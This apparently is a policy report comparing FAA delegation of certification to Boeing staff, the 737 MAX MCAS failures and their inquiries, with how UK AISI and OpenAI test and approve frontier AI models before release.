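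| Choice of tests | Can demand any test needed to determine compliance | Can choose tests that fit the access and time available |
| During the test | Can end a flight at any time | Can stop the institute's own runs, but not the developer's work |
| Serious problem | The applicant must resolve any breach of the rules before certification | The developer decides whether to fix it or delay release |
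| Result | Contributes to an official report and a finding of compliance | Sends findings to the developer and may publish them |

Unlike a test pilot, UK AISI can start the same task twelve times from the same point and record every command. It can also remove a model's safeguards to see what would happen if they failed, without endangering a crew. Repeated tests are particularly useful for finding behaviour that occurs in only one run in ten, although even hundreds of runs may miss a rarer danger.

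A government test pilot can demand much more than UK AISI can, including another flight if the FAA needs it to determine compliance. UK AISI has to ask the company if it wants to read a model's full reasoning, repeat a test after a fix, or check that the public version matches the one it tested.

FAA test pilots and AI institutes differ most in their role in official approval. An FAA pilot's work becomes part of an official decision that the company needs, though the pilot does not personally approve the airliner. UK AISI came closest to such a decision on GPT-6.2 Astra when it said that its results supported OpenAI's rating of the model as "Critical" for cyber ability, the highest level in the company's own safety framework. The institute published its agreement after OpenAI had launched the model.

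## Appointing and supervising manufacturer staff who make official findings

An OpenAI employee who tests a model before release acts only for OpenAI, but a Boeing engineer who approves a test report may be acting for the FAA, even though Boeing pays the engineer's salary. Boeing had more than 1,000 such people, known as unit members, when an expert panel examined the company for the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, published in February 2024. Unit members approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft. Their approvals count as the FAA's own, so the agency has to control who they are and what they may decide, and monitor how their employer treats them.

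### How a company gets an ODA

Section 44702(d) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code lets the FAA delegate the examination, testing and inspection needed for a certificate, and even the issuing of the certificate. Anyone affected by a designee's decision can ask the FAA to reconsider it, and the agency must change a decision that it finds unreasonable or unwarranted.

The FAA used this power in 2005 to write the ODA regulations, which form subpart D of part 183 of its rules. Agency staff follow more detailed instructions, Order 8100.15, when they assess applications and supervise approved companies. The current version of the order is the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2025).

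Under the regulations in the eCFR, a company applies for an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) by listing the functions it wants to perform and showing where the proposed unit would sit in its organisation. It must have enough facilities, staff and relevant experience, including experience of FAA procedures. The FAA must also see a need for the delegation, so a qualified company is not automatically entitled to an ODA.

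The company must also write a procedures manual, which the FAA must approve before it can grant the ODA. The unit may perform only the functions the manual lists, within the limits it sets. The manual also covers the knowledge and training required for each position, the records the company will keep and how it will audit the unit. The company can make some kinds of change on its own if the manual allows, but needs the FAA's approval for the rest.

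If the company moves a facility, reorganises or loses staff in a way that may affect a delegated function, unit members must stop performing that function until the FAA has approved the change. The company can't transfer its ODA, and the authorization expires on the date in the FAA's letter unless the agency renews it.

### Choosing the unit members

Companies originally appointed their own unit members, following the procedures in their manuals. Since January 2022, the FAA has had to approve each new member at any company that uses its ODA in designing aircraft, engines, propellers or equipment. Section 44741 of the U.S. Code gives the agency 30 days to decide and prohibits it from delegating the decision to the company.

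The company can nominate an employee, a contractor, a consultant or someone who works for a supplier. Candidates need the right technical skills, knowledge of the rules they will apply, good moral character and no recent record of serious enforcement action. The FAA may let a company with reliable internal systems use a candidate for up to 30 days while the agency considers the application. If the FAA rejects the candidate, it must review every official decision that person made in the meantime. Congress ordered the FAA to check the qualifications of unit members already working for airliner manufacturers.

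These checks should keep out people who don't know enough to do the work. They are much less likely to show whether a candidate will refuse to sign a finding that a manager badly wants.

### Making a finding and checking the people who make it

Suppose a manufacturer has redesigned a seat fitting, and the FAA has delegated the finding that the fitting is strong enough. A company engineer tests it and argues in a report that the results meet the rule. A unit member with authority in that field reads the report and either approves it for the FAA or sends it back. The company must keep the data and the record of the decision for as long as it holds the ODA, and the FAA can inspect them at any time. After the aircraft enters service, the company must monitor reported problems and tell the agency about any that might make the product unsafe.

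A group of FAA engineers and inspectors, called an Organization Management Team, supervises each ODA. The 2025 order replaced the teams' fixed-schedule inspections of companies with continuing checks based on risk, as the FAA's *Questions and Answers (Q&A)* (2025) explains. For each delegated function, the team considers how serious a mistake would be and how many corrective actions the company has yet to complete. The minimum number of checks rises with the number of unit members who perform the function. The team plans these checks for a period of one to four years, depending on the company's performance and the complexity of its ODA.

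Counting unfinished corrective actions sensibly rewards a company for fixing its problems quickly. But a team that checks less often will probably find fewer problems, and the lower count could then justify even fewer checks. The FAA partly guards against this by also assessing a company's culture and performance, though it keeps the scoring method in an internal document. It has also made visits to the company by its engineers optional. The law still requires the FAA to audit every ODA unit at least once every seven years.

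### Two loyalties

A unit member may help a colleague plan a test in the morning and judge the results for the FAA in the afternoon. Rejecting the results may delay a project that the member's own manager is trying to finish, so the arrangement depends on members setting aside who pays them when they make the decision.

In 2020 Congress made it unlawful for supervisors at airliner manufacturers to interfere with this work. Section 44742 of the U.S. Code defines interference as "blatant or egregious" statements or behaviour, such as threats or harassment, that a reasonable person would think were intended as improper influence. The definition also covers other duties that conflict with a unit member's official ones. A manager who shouts at a unit member for refusing to sign would probably break this law, but one who says nothing about the refusal and recommends someone else for promotion a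 year later probably would not.

The fine is also small. The interference law refers to a general provision in the U.S. Code's *Civil penalties* that sets a maximum of $1,100 per violation for an individual and $75,000 for a larger company, before any adjustment for inflation. A manager would probably worry more about damage to their career. The FAA can still take separate action against the company.

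A unit member who experiences interference must report it to a designated office inside the company. That office investigates and sends its results to the FAA, which means that the employer conducts the first inquiry into its own managers. Several other safeguards make this less of a problem than it might be:

- **Direct contact.** Under section 44736 of the U.S. Code, neither the company nor the FAA may prohibit unit members and agency staff from talking to each other.
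- **FAA advisers.** At companies that make airliners or their engines, the FAA must assign its own specialists to advise the unit members who make findings and to monitor their work.
- **A review team.** The FAA has an Interference Review Team, whose role it extended in the FAA's *N 8100.19*, a notice that continues procedures first published in September 2023.
- **Training.** A 2024 amendment to the law, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Organization designation authorizations*, added annual ethics training for unit members.

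The FAA can also withdraw authority by removing an individual unit member, who may appeal within the agency but not to a court, or by suspending the company's whole ODA. Suspending an ODA the size of Boeing's would be hard, because the FAA would have to replace the work of more than 1,000 people or let much of the company's certification stop. A threat to take back one function is therefore more believable than a threat to suspend the whole ODA.

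### What Congress changed in 2020

The interference law was part of the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020 after the two 737 MAX crashes. The Act also reversed a policy that Congress had adopted in October 2018, less than a month before the first crash.

The 2018 law had required the FAA to "delegate fully" every function listed in a company's manual. The agency could limit a function only if an inspection or investigation after the delegation showed that safety and the public interest required the limit. It then had to help the company regain full authority. The law also required the FAA's new ODA office to ensure that companies made full use of their delegated powers.

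The 2020 Act deleted these provisions. The FAA can now keep a function for itself without first having to find that the company performed it badly. In April 2021 the FAA also made the ODA office report directly to the agency's head of aviation safety.

The Act's most specific limit applies to critical design features of airliners, meaning those whose failure, alone or combined with other failures, could cause a hazardous or catastrophic condition. The FAA may not delegate a finding of compliance for such a feature, or the review of its safety assessment, until the agency has validated the underlying assumptions about human factors. A safety assessment might assume, for example, that pilots will recognise a malfunction within a few seconds and respond correctly. The company's unit members may well share their colleagues' assumption, so someone outside the company needs to question it.

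Under this limit, the FAA can still delegate the finding once it has validated the assumptions. The limit doesn't apply to routine tasks, and the FAA decides which tasks are routine. The limit's effect will depend on how closely the agency examines each assumption before delegating the rest of the work.

In July 2024 the FAA invited comments on a draft order to implement the Act, covering the approval of unit members, the FAA advisers and the rules on interference (FAA, 2024). It issued the final order on 1 October 2025, nearly five years after the Act. Companies had a year from the order's effective date to submit revised manuals, although some of the Act's requirements already applied.

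### What the expert panel found at Boeing

The Act required an expert panel to review every company with an ODA for designing and producing airliners, which in practice meant Boeing. The law provided for 24 members from NASA, the FAA, airlines, unions, other companies with ODAs and elsewhere. A recommendation needed the support of at least 18 members, so the panel's 53 recommendations had broad backing among people with different interests. Members read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys by the company and two unions, and conducted more than 250 interviews.

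Boeing had already tried to make its unit members more independent. In 2021 it separated the administration of the ODA from its design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson to help unit members with their concerns. The panel found that the new structure left fewer opportunities for interference. But managers could still retaliate through pay, or through the rankings that decide who is furloughed first. Some unit members said that their assignments had changed without their asking, or that their managers had treated them differently.

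The reorganisation was also incomplete. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. An engineer's company supervisor, who had power over their pay and career, could also take part in the annual audit of their official work. This seems the most serious of the panel's findings about independence, because it gave line managers a formal part in judging decisions that were supposed to be independent of them.

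Many employees preferred to report safety concerns to their managers because they did not trust Boeing's reporting system to keep them anonymous. That may work well when the manager is sympathetic, but it helps little when the complaint is about the manager.

The panel's evidence shows gaps in the safeguards more clearly than it shows how often managers exploited them. The panel did not publish a count of unit members who had experienced retaliation. Boeing's lawyers had briefed some employees before their interviews, which might have made them more cautious. But people with a grievance might have been more willing to talk. Boeing could have helped settle the matter with its own figures, but it gave the panel no measurements of whether its reforms were working.

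The FAA was responsible for some of the problems. In interviews, agency staff described cases where FAA managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the agency's oversight team and a unit member, without consulting either. The unit member, a Boeing engineer, had presumably taken a stricter view than the FAA managers. FAA staff also sometimes asked unit members about suppliers and quality control, which were outside the members' official duties. Such requests risk turning a unit member into the agency's informant, and colleagues may then be less willing to discuss problems openly.

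The FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations in September 2024, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). Forty-four were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both.

### Why the European system is not delegation

A European manufacturer with a Design Organisation Approval (DOA) declares in its own name that its design complies with the rules, and its engineers do not act for EASA. Before the company makes this declaration, one engineer prepares the evidence that part of the design meets a rule, and a different engineer checks and signs it. EASA checks as much of the evidence as its level of involvement requires, and issues the type certificate itself.

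| | American ODA | European DOA |
|---|---|---|
| For whom does the engineer who signs act? | The FAA | The company |
| Who chooses that engineer? | The company nominates and the FAA approves | The company, under procedures that EASA oversees |
| What does the signature mean? | The FAA finds that the design complies | The company has independently checked its own evidence |
| What can the regulator withdraw? | The person's authority, a function or the whole ODA | The company's approval or some of its privileges |

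If a unit member wrongly approves a design, the FAA has made a wrong finding through its representative. If a European engineer makes the same mistake, the company has made a false statement, and EASA may have been wrong to rely on it. The European arrangement makes responsibility clearer, and no employee has to act part-time as a public official. But a European engineer under pressure from a manager cannot reply that the decision belongs to the regulator.

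The practical difference is smaller for the minor design changes that EASA leaves to approved companies. The company clears these under a privilege and does not represent the agency. But in both systems, a change can go ahead without a government employee looking at it first, and the manufacturer pays the person who signs.

American law would allow something closer to the European approach. In 2003 Congress authorized the FAA to issue "design organization certificates" from the end of 2010, but the agency still relies on ODAs.

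### Expertise, speed and independence

One argument for delegation is that a manufacturer's engineers have often worked on a design for years, while an FAA engineer would need time to catch up. Another is that the manufacturer's engineers can approve a report the day it is ready, without waiting for a government specialist.

The FAA also gives administrative reasons. It states in its 2025 order that managing organisations is more efficient than managing many individual designees, and it plans to shift work towards ODAs, according to NATA's *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025). NATA represents aviation businesses, which benefit from quicker approvals. The expert panel, which had no such interest as a body, also wanted Boeing to maintain and expand its supply of unit members, but its task was to improve the ODA, not to decide whether Boeing should have one.

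The expertise argument for delegation weakens when a company loses experienced staff. The panel found that Boeing had enough unit members but that their experience was declining, because many senior people had left or retired during the pandemic. Engineers outside Washington state felt isolated and had little organised mentoring. The FAA was also losing experienced people from its oversight of Boeing. If both lose expertise at once, the company will make more mistakes and the regulator will notice fewer of them.

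The FAA's efficiency also depends on good supervision. In 2004, the Government Accountability Office found that the agency monitored its designees inconsistently. Over time, FAA engineers who rarely make findings themselves may also lose the ability to judge other people's.

This evidence suggests that a unit member's independence depends less on their legal status than on who controls their pay, promotion and next assignment. It does not show that the FAA should stop delegating. Taking these personnel decisions away from managers responsible for the aircraft's schedule would cost little compared with hiring hundreds of government engineers. The panel was more cautious and asked Boeing and the FAA to consider removing managers outside the ODA from the annual audits.

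### How Boeing lost and regained one function

Between 2019 and 2026, the FAA took back part of Boeing's delegated authority without ending its ODA. That part concerned airworthiness certificates. Each new aircraft needs one, in addition to the type certificate for its design, before an airline can fly it.

The two certificates protect against different mistakes. In January 2024 a panel came off a 737 MAX in flight because the bolts that should have held it were missing. The design called for the bolts, so an inspector comparing the aircraft with the drawings could in principle have noticed the fault. But the flight-control software involved in the two MAX crashes was part of the approved design, so an inspector could have confirmed that an aircraft matched its drawings and still have passed it with the dangerous software.

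The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production quality problems. FAA inspectors issued the certificates instead. Both withdrawals came before the 2024 panel accident, according to the FAA's dates, although Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) links the loss of authority to that accident.

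In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years from 1 June. From 29 September it let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA issuing them in alternate weeks, according to the FAA's *Boeing Airworthiness Certificates* (2025). The agency argued that this would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly, where they could find a fault before other parts covered it.

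Alternating weeks also let the FAA compare the two groups, because both were signing off aircraft from the same production system over the same months. On 17 July 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that production quality findings over the previous eight months had been comparable whichever group issued the certificates. It let Boeing issue them for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July.

This is better evidence than a general assurance that Boeing had improved, but the FAA's announcement included no figures. Boeing also knew the agency was comparing the results and had a strong reason to be careful. Claims Journal describes the progress behind the decision as crucial to Boeing's efforts to increase deliveries and improve its finances. Unit members may face more pressure now that the FAA is no longer signing every other week, so the agency's later inspections will be a harder test of their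 independence.

The comparison also provides very little evidence about Boeing's design work, because it measured the quality of finished aircraft. A unit member who decides whether a new flight-control system meets the rules needs different skills from one who checks a completed 787, and may face pressure from different managers. The FAA will have to consider both kinds of work when the current ODA expires at the end of May 2028.

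## What the 737 MAX showed about delegation and regulator testing

The Boeing 737 MAX went through both of aviation's main safeguards. FAA pilots flew it before the agency approved it in March 2017, and members of Boeing's delegated unit made many of the official findings. Two of the aircraft then crashed within five months because new flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor. Some investigators concluded that delegation had hidden the danger from the FAA, while others blamed poor communication and mistaken assumptions about pilots. Even if the FAA had made the findings itself, it would probably have missed the danger, because its engineers did not know how the software had changed.

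### MCAS and the two accidents

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous generation of 737, and they sit in a different position on the wing. In some conditions, this made the nose tend to rise. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that brings the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS changed how heavy the control column felt to the pilot and helped the aircraft meet the FAA's handling rules.

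MCAS responds to the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The MAX has a sensor for this on each side of the fuselage, but the original MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down. Pilots could counter the movement with switches on the control column, but MCAS could then start again. In its review of the redesigned aircraft, the FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues.

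Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. MCAS had pushed the nose down more than 20 times, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, but an extra pilot in the cockpit recognised it and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. That flight's captain did not record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know that cutting the power had worked.

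On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. MCAS had activated four times. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

Maintenance may have contributed to the Lion Air accident, since a mechanic had installed the faulty refurbished sensor the day before. But sensors fail, and certification is supposed to ensure that one bad reading cannot bring down an airliner.

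### How MCAS changed during certification

Boeing submitted its initial application for the MAX in January 2012, according to the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020). It sought an amended type certificate, which extends the approval of an existing design, so it had to show compliance mainly for the parts it was changing and the parts those changes affected.

After the accidents, the FAA asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, to study how it had certified the flight controls. The team's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), pointed out a gap in the certification rules. MCAS depended on the angle-of-attack sensors, but they fell outside the certification review because Boeing had not changed them and MCAS did not affect them. The rules did not require anyone to examine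 the existing parts that a change depended on.

The FAA heard about MCAS early, but not in much detail. At a May 2012 briefing, Boeing gave it two lines in 482 slides, Insurance Journal (2020) reported. That year, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". The House committee found no evidence that any of the four unit members who knew about this told the FAA. Boeing had no legal duty to report it.

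In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to the speed trim system, which already moved the stabiliser automatically. According to the minutes of their meeting, emphasising a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A unit member agreed with the plan. Boeing's engineers had some reason to regard MCAS as familiar, because a version was already flying on a military tanker based on the 767. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review thought the differences were important enough to make it novel on the 737.

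Boeing's safety assessment covered an early version of MCAS that worked only at high speed, in tight turns that airline pilots would rarely fly. The assessment rated one type of MCAS failure as "hazardous", so the combined probability had to be no more than one in ten million. Boeing multiplied the probability of the system failing by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight envelope, the range of conditions in which it can fly. With that allowance, a failure probability of one in 10,000 was low enough:

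10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests and was not meant for this calculation. The figure is also of little use for understanding the accidents, in which a false sensor reading triggered MCAS shortly after an ordinary take-off.

Flight tests then showed that the MAX did not behave acceptably as it approached a stall, when the angle of attack becomes too high for the wing to produce enough lift. In March 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that extended MCAS to low speeds. MCAS could now move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, compared with 0.6 degrees in the original design.

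Hours after that approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA agreed, but the official responsible thought MCAS still had its original design. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign with the request.

Boeing also revised its own hazard assessment in 2016, concluding that the aircraft could be lost if a pilot took more than ten seconds to react, but it assumed that pilots would respond within four. It did not send this revision to the FAA, according to *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, a Seattle Times article on the 2020 timeline carried by The Columbian. The safety assessment that Boeing used for certification still described the high-speed version, because Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and that the low-speed extension did not require an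 update.

### When the FAA handed over the findings

While MCAS was changing, the FAA was giving Boeing more control over the project. In late 2013 it had delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans, or 32%. Three years later it had delegated 79 out of 91, or 87%, and by March 2017 it had delegated them all. The Joint Authorities Technical Review gives a starting figure of about 40%, but also found that the FAA later delegated plans it had originally kept.

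These percentages count plans of very different importance, so which plans were delegated matters more. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reported that the plans delegated by 2016 included those for flight controls and the stabiliser, which covered MCAS. The FAA had at first kept the system safety documents related to MCAS for itself.

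Boeing sent the FAA safety assessments covering MCAS in November 2016 and January 2017, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). An FAA engineer reviewed the system safety assessment and recommended that the agency grant Boeing's request to oversee the system. He later told the Inspector General that he had not known about the increase in MCAS's power.

The FAA delegated all the plans to Boeing but kept some of the flight-test reports, and its own pilots flew official tests. It issued the amended type certificate on 8 March 2017.

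### What the test pilots knew and did not test

The FAA pilots who flew the MAX in the summer of 2016 knew that Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds. Key FAA certification engineers did not, and neither did the staff who decided how much training airline pilots would need, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). A test pilot could see that MCAS improved the aircraft's handling near a stall, but the engineers were responsible for asking what would happen if it activated at the wrong time.

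According to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*, some of the last control-system flights, in late 2016, also used the older, weaker version of MCAS. Those flights could not have shown how the final version behaved, however carefully the crews flew them.

The most important omission was a failed angle-of-attack sensor with all its effects in the cockpit. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the faulty sensor had set off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall. The crew also saw warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and a warning light for the system that adjusts the feel of the controls. Then the stabiliser began to move. The pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first.

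Boeing had used a simulator to test how pilots would respond to an unexpected stabiliser movement, but had not reproduced the sensor failure that could cause it. In September 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) criticised this and recommended that manufacturers consider the effect of several simultaneous alerts when they estimate how pilots will respond. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not fully assessed the crew's workload after a sensor failure with MCAS installed, and that nobody had designed a human-factors test for MCAS.

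Boeing had an analysis of combined failures that might have revealed the problem. For the angle-of-attack sensors, it covered only the worst case, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading. Boeing had already given this case the highest severity rating, catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. This was a serious error because MCAS made a much more likely failure, a false reading from one sensor, far more dangerous.

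The FAA never saw this analysis, because Boeing treated it as an internal document. EASA had already recommended that Boeing submit it as part of the evidence for certification.

### The four-second assumption

FAA guidance for test flights often assumed that a pilot would take one second to recognise a malfunction and another three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move a little over one degree in those four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily correct. At the same rate, the redesigned MCAS would reach its 2.5-degree limit in only about nine seconds.

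The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study supporting the four-second figure. The figure came from guidance on how long test pilots should wait before responding to a fault they were expecting, but manufacturers had come to use it to predict how quickly airline crews would respond. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer response times, even for some events the pilots knew were coming.

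Boeing also assumed that pilots would return the stabiliser to its proper position after each activation, which would make a second activation no worse than the first. But if the pilots corrected only part of the movement, the next activation would start from a more dangerous position. The crews in both accidents did not respond as Boeing had expected.

### What the inquiries examined

Six official reports between 2019 and 2021 covered different parts of this history. The NTSB focused on assumptions about pilots, and Insurance Journal (2019) summarised the agency's recommendations as a call for better flight testing of systems like MCAS. The Transportation Department's Special Committee reviewed the certification process more generally. According to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022), the committee reported on 16 January 2020 and the FAA published its response that May.

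| Inquiry | Scope | Main conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| NTSB, September 2019 | Assumptions about how pilots respond to failures | Manufacturers should account for multiple alerts and test their assumptions more realistically |
| Joint Authorities Technical Review, October 2019 | Certification of the MAX's flight controls | The FAA knew too little about MCAS, and its involvement would probably have made the design safer |
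| Special Committee, January 2020 | The FAA's certification process | The process was effective and should keep delegation, but needed improvement |
| Department of Transportation OIG, June 2020 | A history of the certification and the response to the first accident | Boeing gave the FAA limited information about MCAS; the report made no recommendations |
| House committee, September 2020 | Design, development and certification of the MAX | Boeing withheld crucial information, and FAA oversight was "grossly insufficient" |
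| Department of Transportation OIG, February 2021 | FAA certification guidance and oversight of Boeing's ODA | Both organisations followed the process, but it had serious weaknesses |

The Joint Authorities Technical Review had the most detailed technical evidence, and its FAA members had not worked on certifying the MAX. But the team met for only four weeks in total, and it published its members' recommendations without requiring consensus. The House committee had more time and much more material, including about 600,000 pages of records. The Democratic majority's staff wrote its report, which is considerably harsher in language than the technical reports.

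The Department of Transportation Inspector General's final audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted them all. The Inspector General's online record still lists two as open. One of these is for the FAA to update its rule on changed products to cover new technology in old designs, the combination that allowed MCAS through without proper scrutiny.

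### Pressure on Boeing's unit members

Boeing surveyed its unit members in 2016, while they were working on the MAX. Of those who responded, 39% said they perceived "undue pressure" and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the House committee.

In 2015, the Inspector General reported that many Boeing engineers who worked on the FAA's behalf felt undue pressure from managers. The FAA's interviews with unit members also led it to require corrective action, and in November 2018 it began a compliance action against Boeing over the issue, according to FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems* (2020). *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) describes documented cases in which Boeing managers pushed for quick findings without giving staff enough time to review the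 evidence.

The 39% figure is alarming for a system that depends on independent judgement. It may overestimate the share of all unit members who felt pressure if those who had were more likely to answer, or underestimate it if some were afraid to. It also does not show that anyone approved MCAS against their better judgement, and none of the inquiries established that a unit member had recognised the full danger and signed under pressure.

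Several unit members kept relevant information inside Boeing. In 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016, one raised concerns about repeated activations and faulty sensor data. These were very nearly the conditions that caused the accidents. Boeing did not properly address the 2016 concerns, and the unit member did not report them to the FAA.

Boeing's procedures made such a report difficult. A unit member with a technical problem first had to try to solve it inside the ODA. They could contact FAA specialists directly only to understand an FAA-documented method of showing compliance, and afterward had to summarize the conversation for the ODA. Congress has since prohibited companies from blocking this kind of contact.

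### Did delegation hide the hazard?

The House committee concluded that excessive delegation had weakened the FAA's oversight. The best support for that view is its evidence that unit members, who were supposed to represent the FAA, knew about the ten-second simulator test and the single sensor. An FAA engineer with the same knowledge would have had no manager at Boeing to please. In a draft survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff from 2020, 43% of respondents also believed the agency delegated too much certification work.

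The Special Committee supported delegation and judged the certification system effective. Its view was closer to that of the House committee's senior Republicans, who argued that the FAA had followed its process but relied on assumptions that it and Boeing now had to re-evaluate (AJOT, *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737*). In this view, the accidents resulted from those assumptions and from poor communication, which the FAA could correct without taking much work back from manufacturers.

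If the FAA had delegated nothing to Boeing but had received the same documents, its engineers would still have read a safety assessment that left out the low-speed version of MCAS. They would not have had Boeing's revised hazard assessment or its analysis of combined failures. The description of MCAS would still have been spread over several documents, many of them revisions of papers written for the previous 737.

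The evidence of what the engineers would have done is fairly good, because FAA employees made some of the important decisions themselves. The engineer who reviewed the safety assessment did not notice that it was out of date. The official who agreed to remove MCAS from the manual was misinformed about how powerful it was.

FAA staff also asked Boeing whether many small differences between the old and new 737s might together require more pilot training. Boeing replied that FAA guidance did not require it to consider cumulative effects, and the FAA accepted this answer in January 2016. Delegation does not explain any of these decisions, so it is hard to see why an FAA signature on the MCAS finding would have changed the outcome.

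But an FAA engineer responsible for the finding would have had more reason to ask questions. In January 2019, after the Lion Air accident, the agency analyzed MCAS in detail for the first time and concluded that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood the system from the safety assessment. A careful engineer might have reached the same conclusion in 2016 and sent the assessment back. The FAA's test pilots could also have told that engineer about the low-speed extension if someone had arranged for them to talk.

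The Joint Authorities Technical Review said that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. If FAA technical staff had been fully aware of the details, it said, they would probably have demanded a separate analysis of this unusual use of the stabiliser. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise or lower the nose. This account is plausible, but it depends on the FAA learning the details, and retaining the finding instead of delegating it would not have guaranteed that. The review also said that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays properly engaged.

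This test also raises a problem for the Special Committee's explanation. The four-second assumption came from FAA guidance, so an FAA engineer would probably have accepted it, as Boeing did. That supports the committee's emphasis on assumptions but makes it harder to call the system sound. If two organisations can follow a process correctly and still approve an aircraft with this fault, the process needs more than better communication.

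"Poor communication" also understates what Boeing did. Its employees agreed in 2013 to play down MCAS because they feared closer scrutiny, and a more accurate briefing could have prompted the FAA to investigate. Some other omissions may have been honest mistakes, particularly where engineers believed the high-speed case was the dangerous one.

Delegation seems to have been a contributing cause, because it kept some warnings inside Boeing and gave FAA engineers less reason to study MCAS. The larger weakness was that the FAA relied on Boeing to identify which changes were significant. It would have done so even without unit members, since an applicant always knows its design first and describes it to the regulator. EASA's risk classes also depend on the applicant's descriptions. EASA and Canada's regulator had both reviewed Boeing's development process for the MAX before the accidents, and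 neither prevented the aircraft from entering service with the fault. This is weak evidence about delegation, however, because foreign authorities rely heavily on the FAA's work when they accept an American design.

### Testing what nobody has described

A test covers only the behaviour that the tester knows to look for. On the MAX, someone would first have had to realise that one false sensor reading could set off MCAS repeatedly while the crew was dealing with other alarms. Test pilots could then have tried this in a simulator in an afternoon.

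Several recommendations in the Joint Authorities Technical Review are meant to make that realisation more likely. Applicants would list every proposed change, however trivial, and describe each system and its connections to others. They would also test what happens when pilots do not respond as expected, for example if they fail to correct the stabiliser. The team also wanted the whole aircraft reviewed at intervals during certification, so that a late change could not leave everyone relying on an old assessment.

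Even a well-chosen test may mislead a regulator if the applicant can coach the participants. Every regulator knew about MCAS by the time Boeing sought approval to return the MAX to service, but investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced an FAA simulator test of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

The same limit applies to UK AISI, which can run a cyber exercise hundreds of times and learn nothing about a risk the exercise does not include.

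## Judging the tests that AI developers run on their own models

Before Boeing could sell the 737 MAX, it had to convince people acting for the FAA that the design met published rules. OpenAI needed only its own approval to release GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. UK AISI had also tested the model, but OpenAI wrote the standard, judged the results and decided to go ahead.

### From framework to release

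Each leading developer has a safety framework, a document that lists the dangers it will test for and the level of ability at which it will add protections. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement, and sets two thresholds for each. A model counts as "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and as "Critical" if it could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

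Testing starts with automated tests, which are easy enough to repeat often. If a model appears from the results to be near a threshold, specialists examine it more closely, while other staff test the safeguards. Under the 2025 edition, a committee of OpenAI employees called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and recommends whether to release the model. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, makes the decision, and a committee of the board can review it.

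OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra despite rating it "Critical" for cyber ability. In the 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework, the company had said it would halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Presumably it either decided that it now had them or changed the commitment, and it could do either without anyone's permission. The FAA would not relax a rule for Boeing because Airbus had ignored it, but the same edition let OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI publicly acknowledged doing so.

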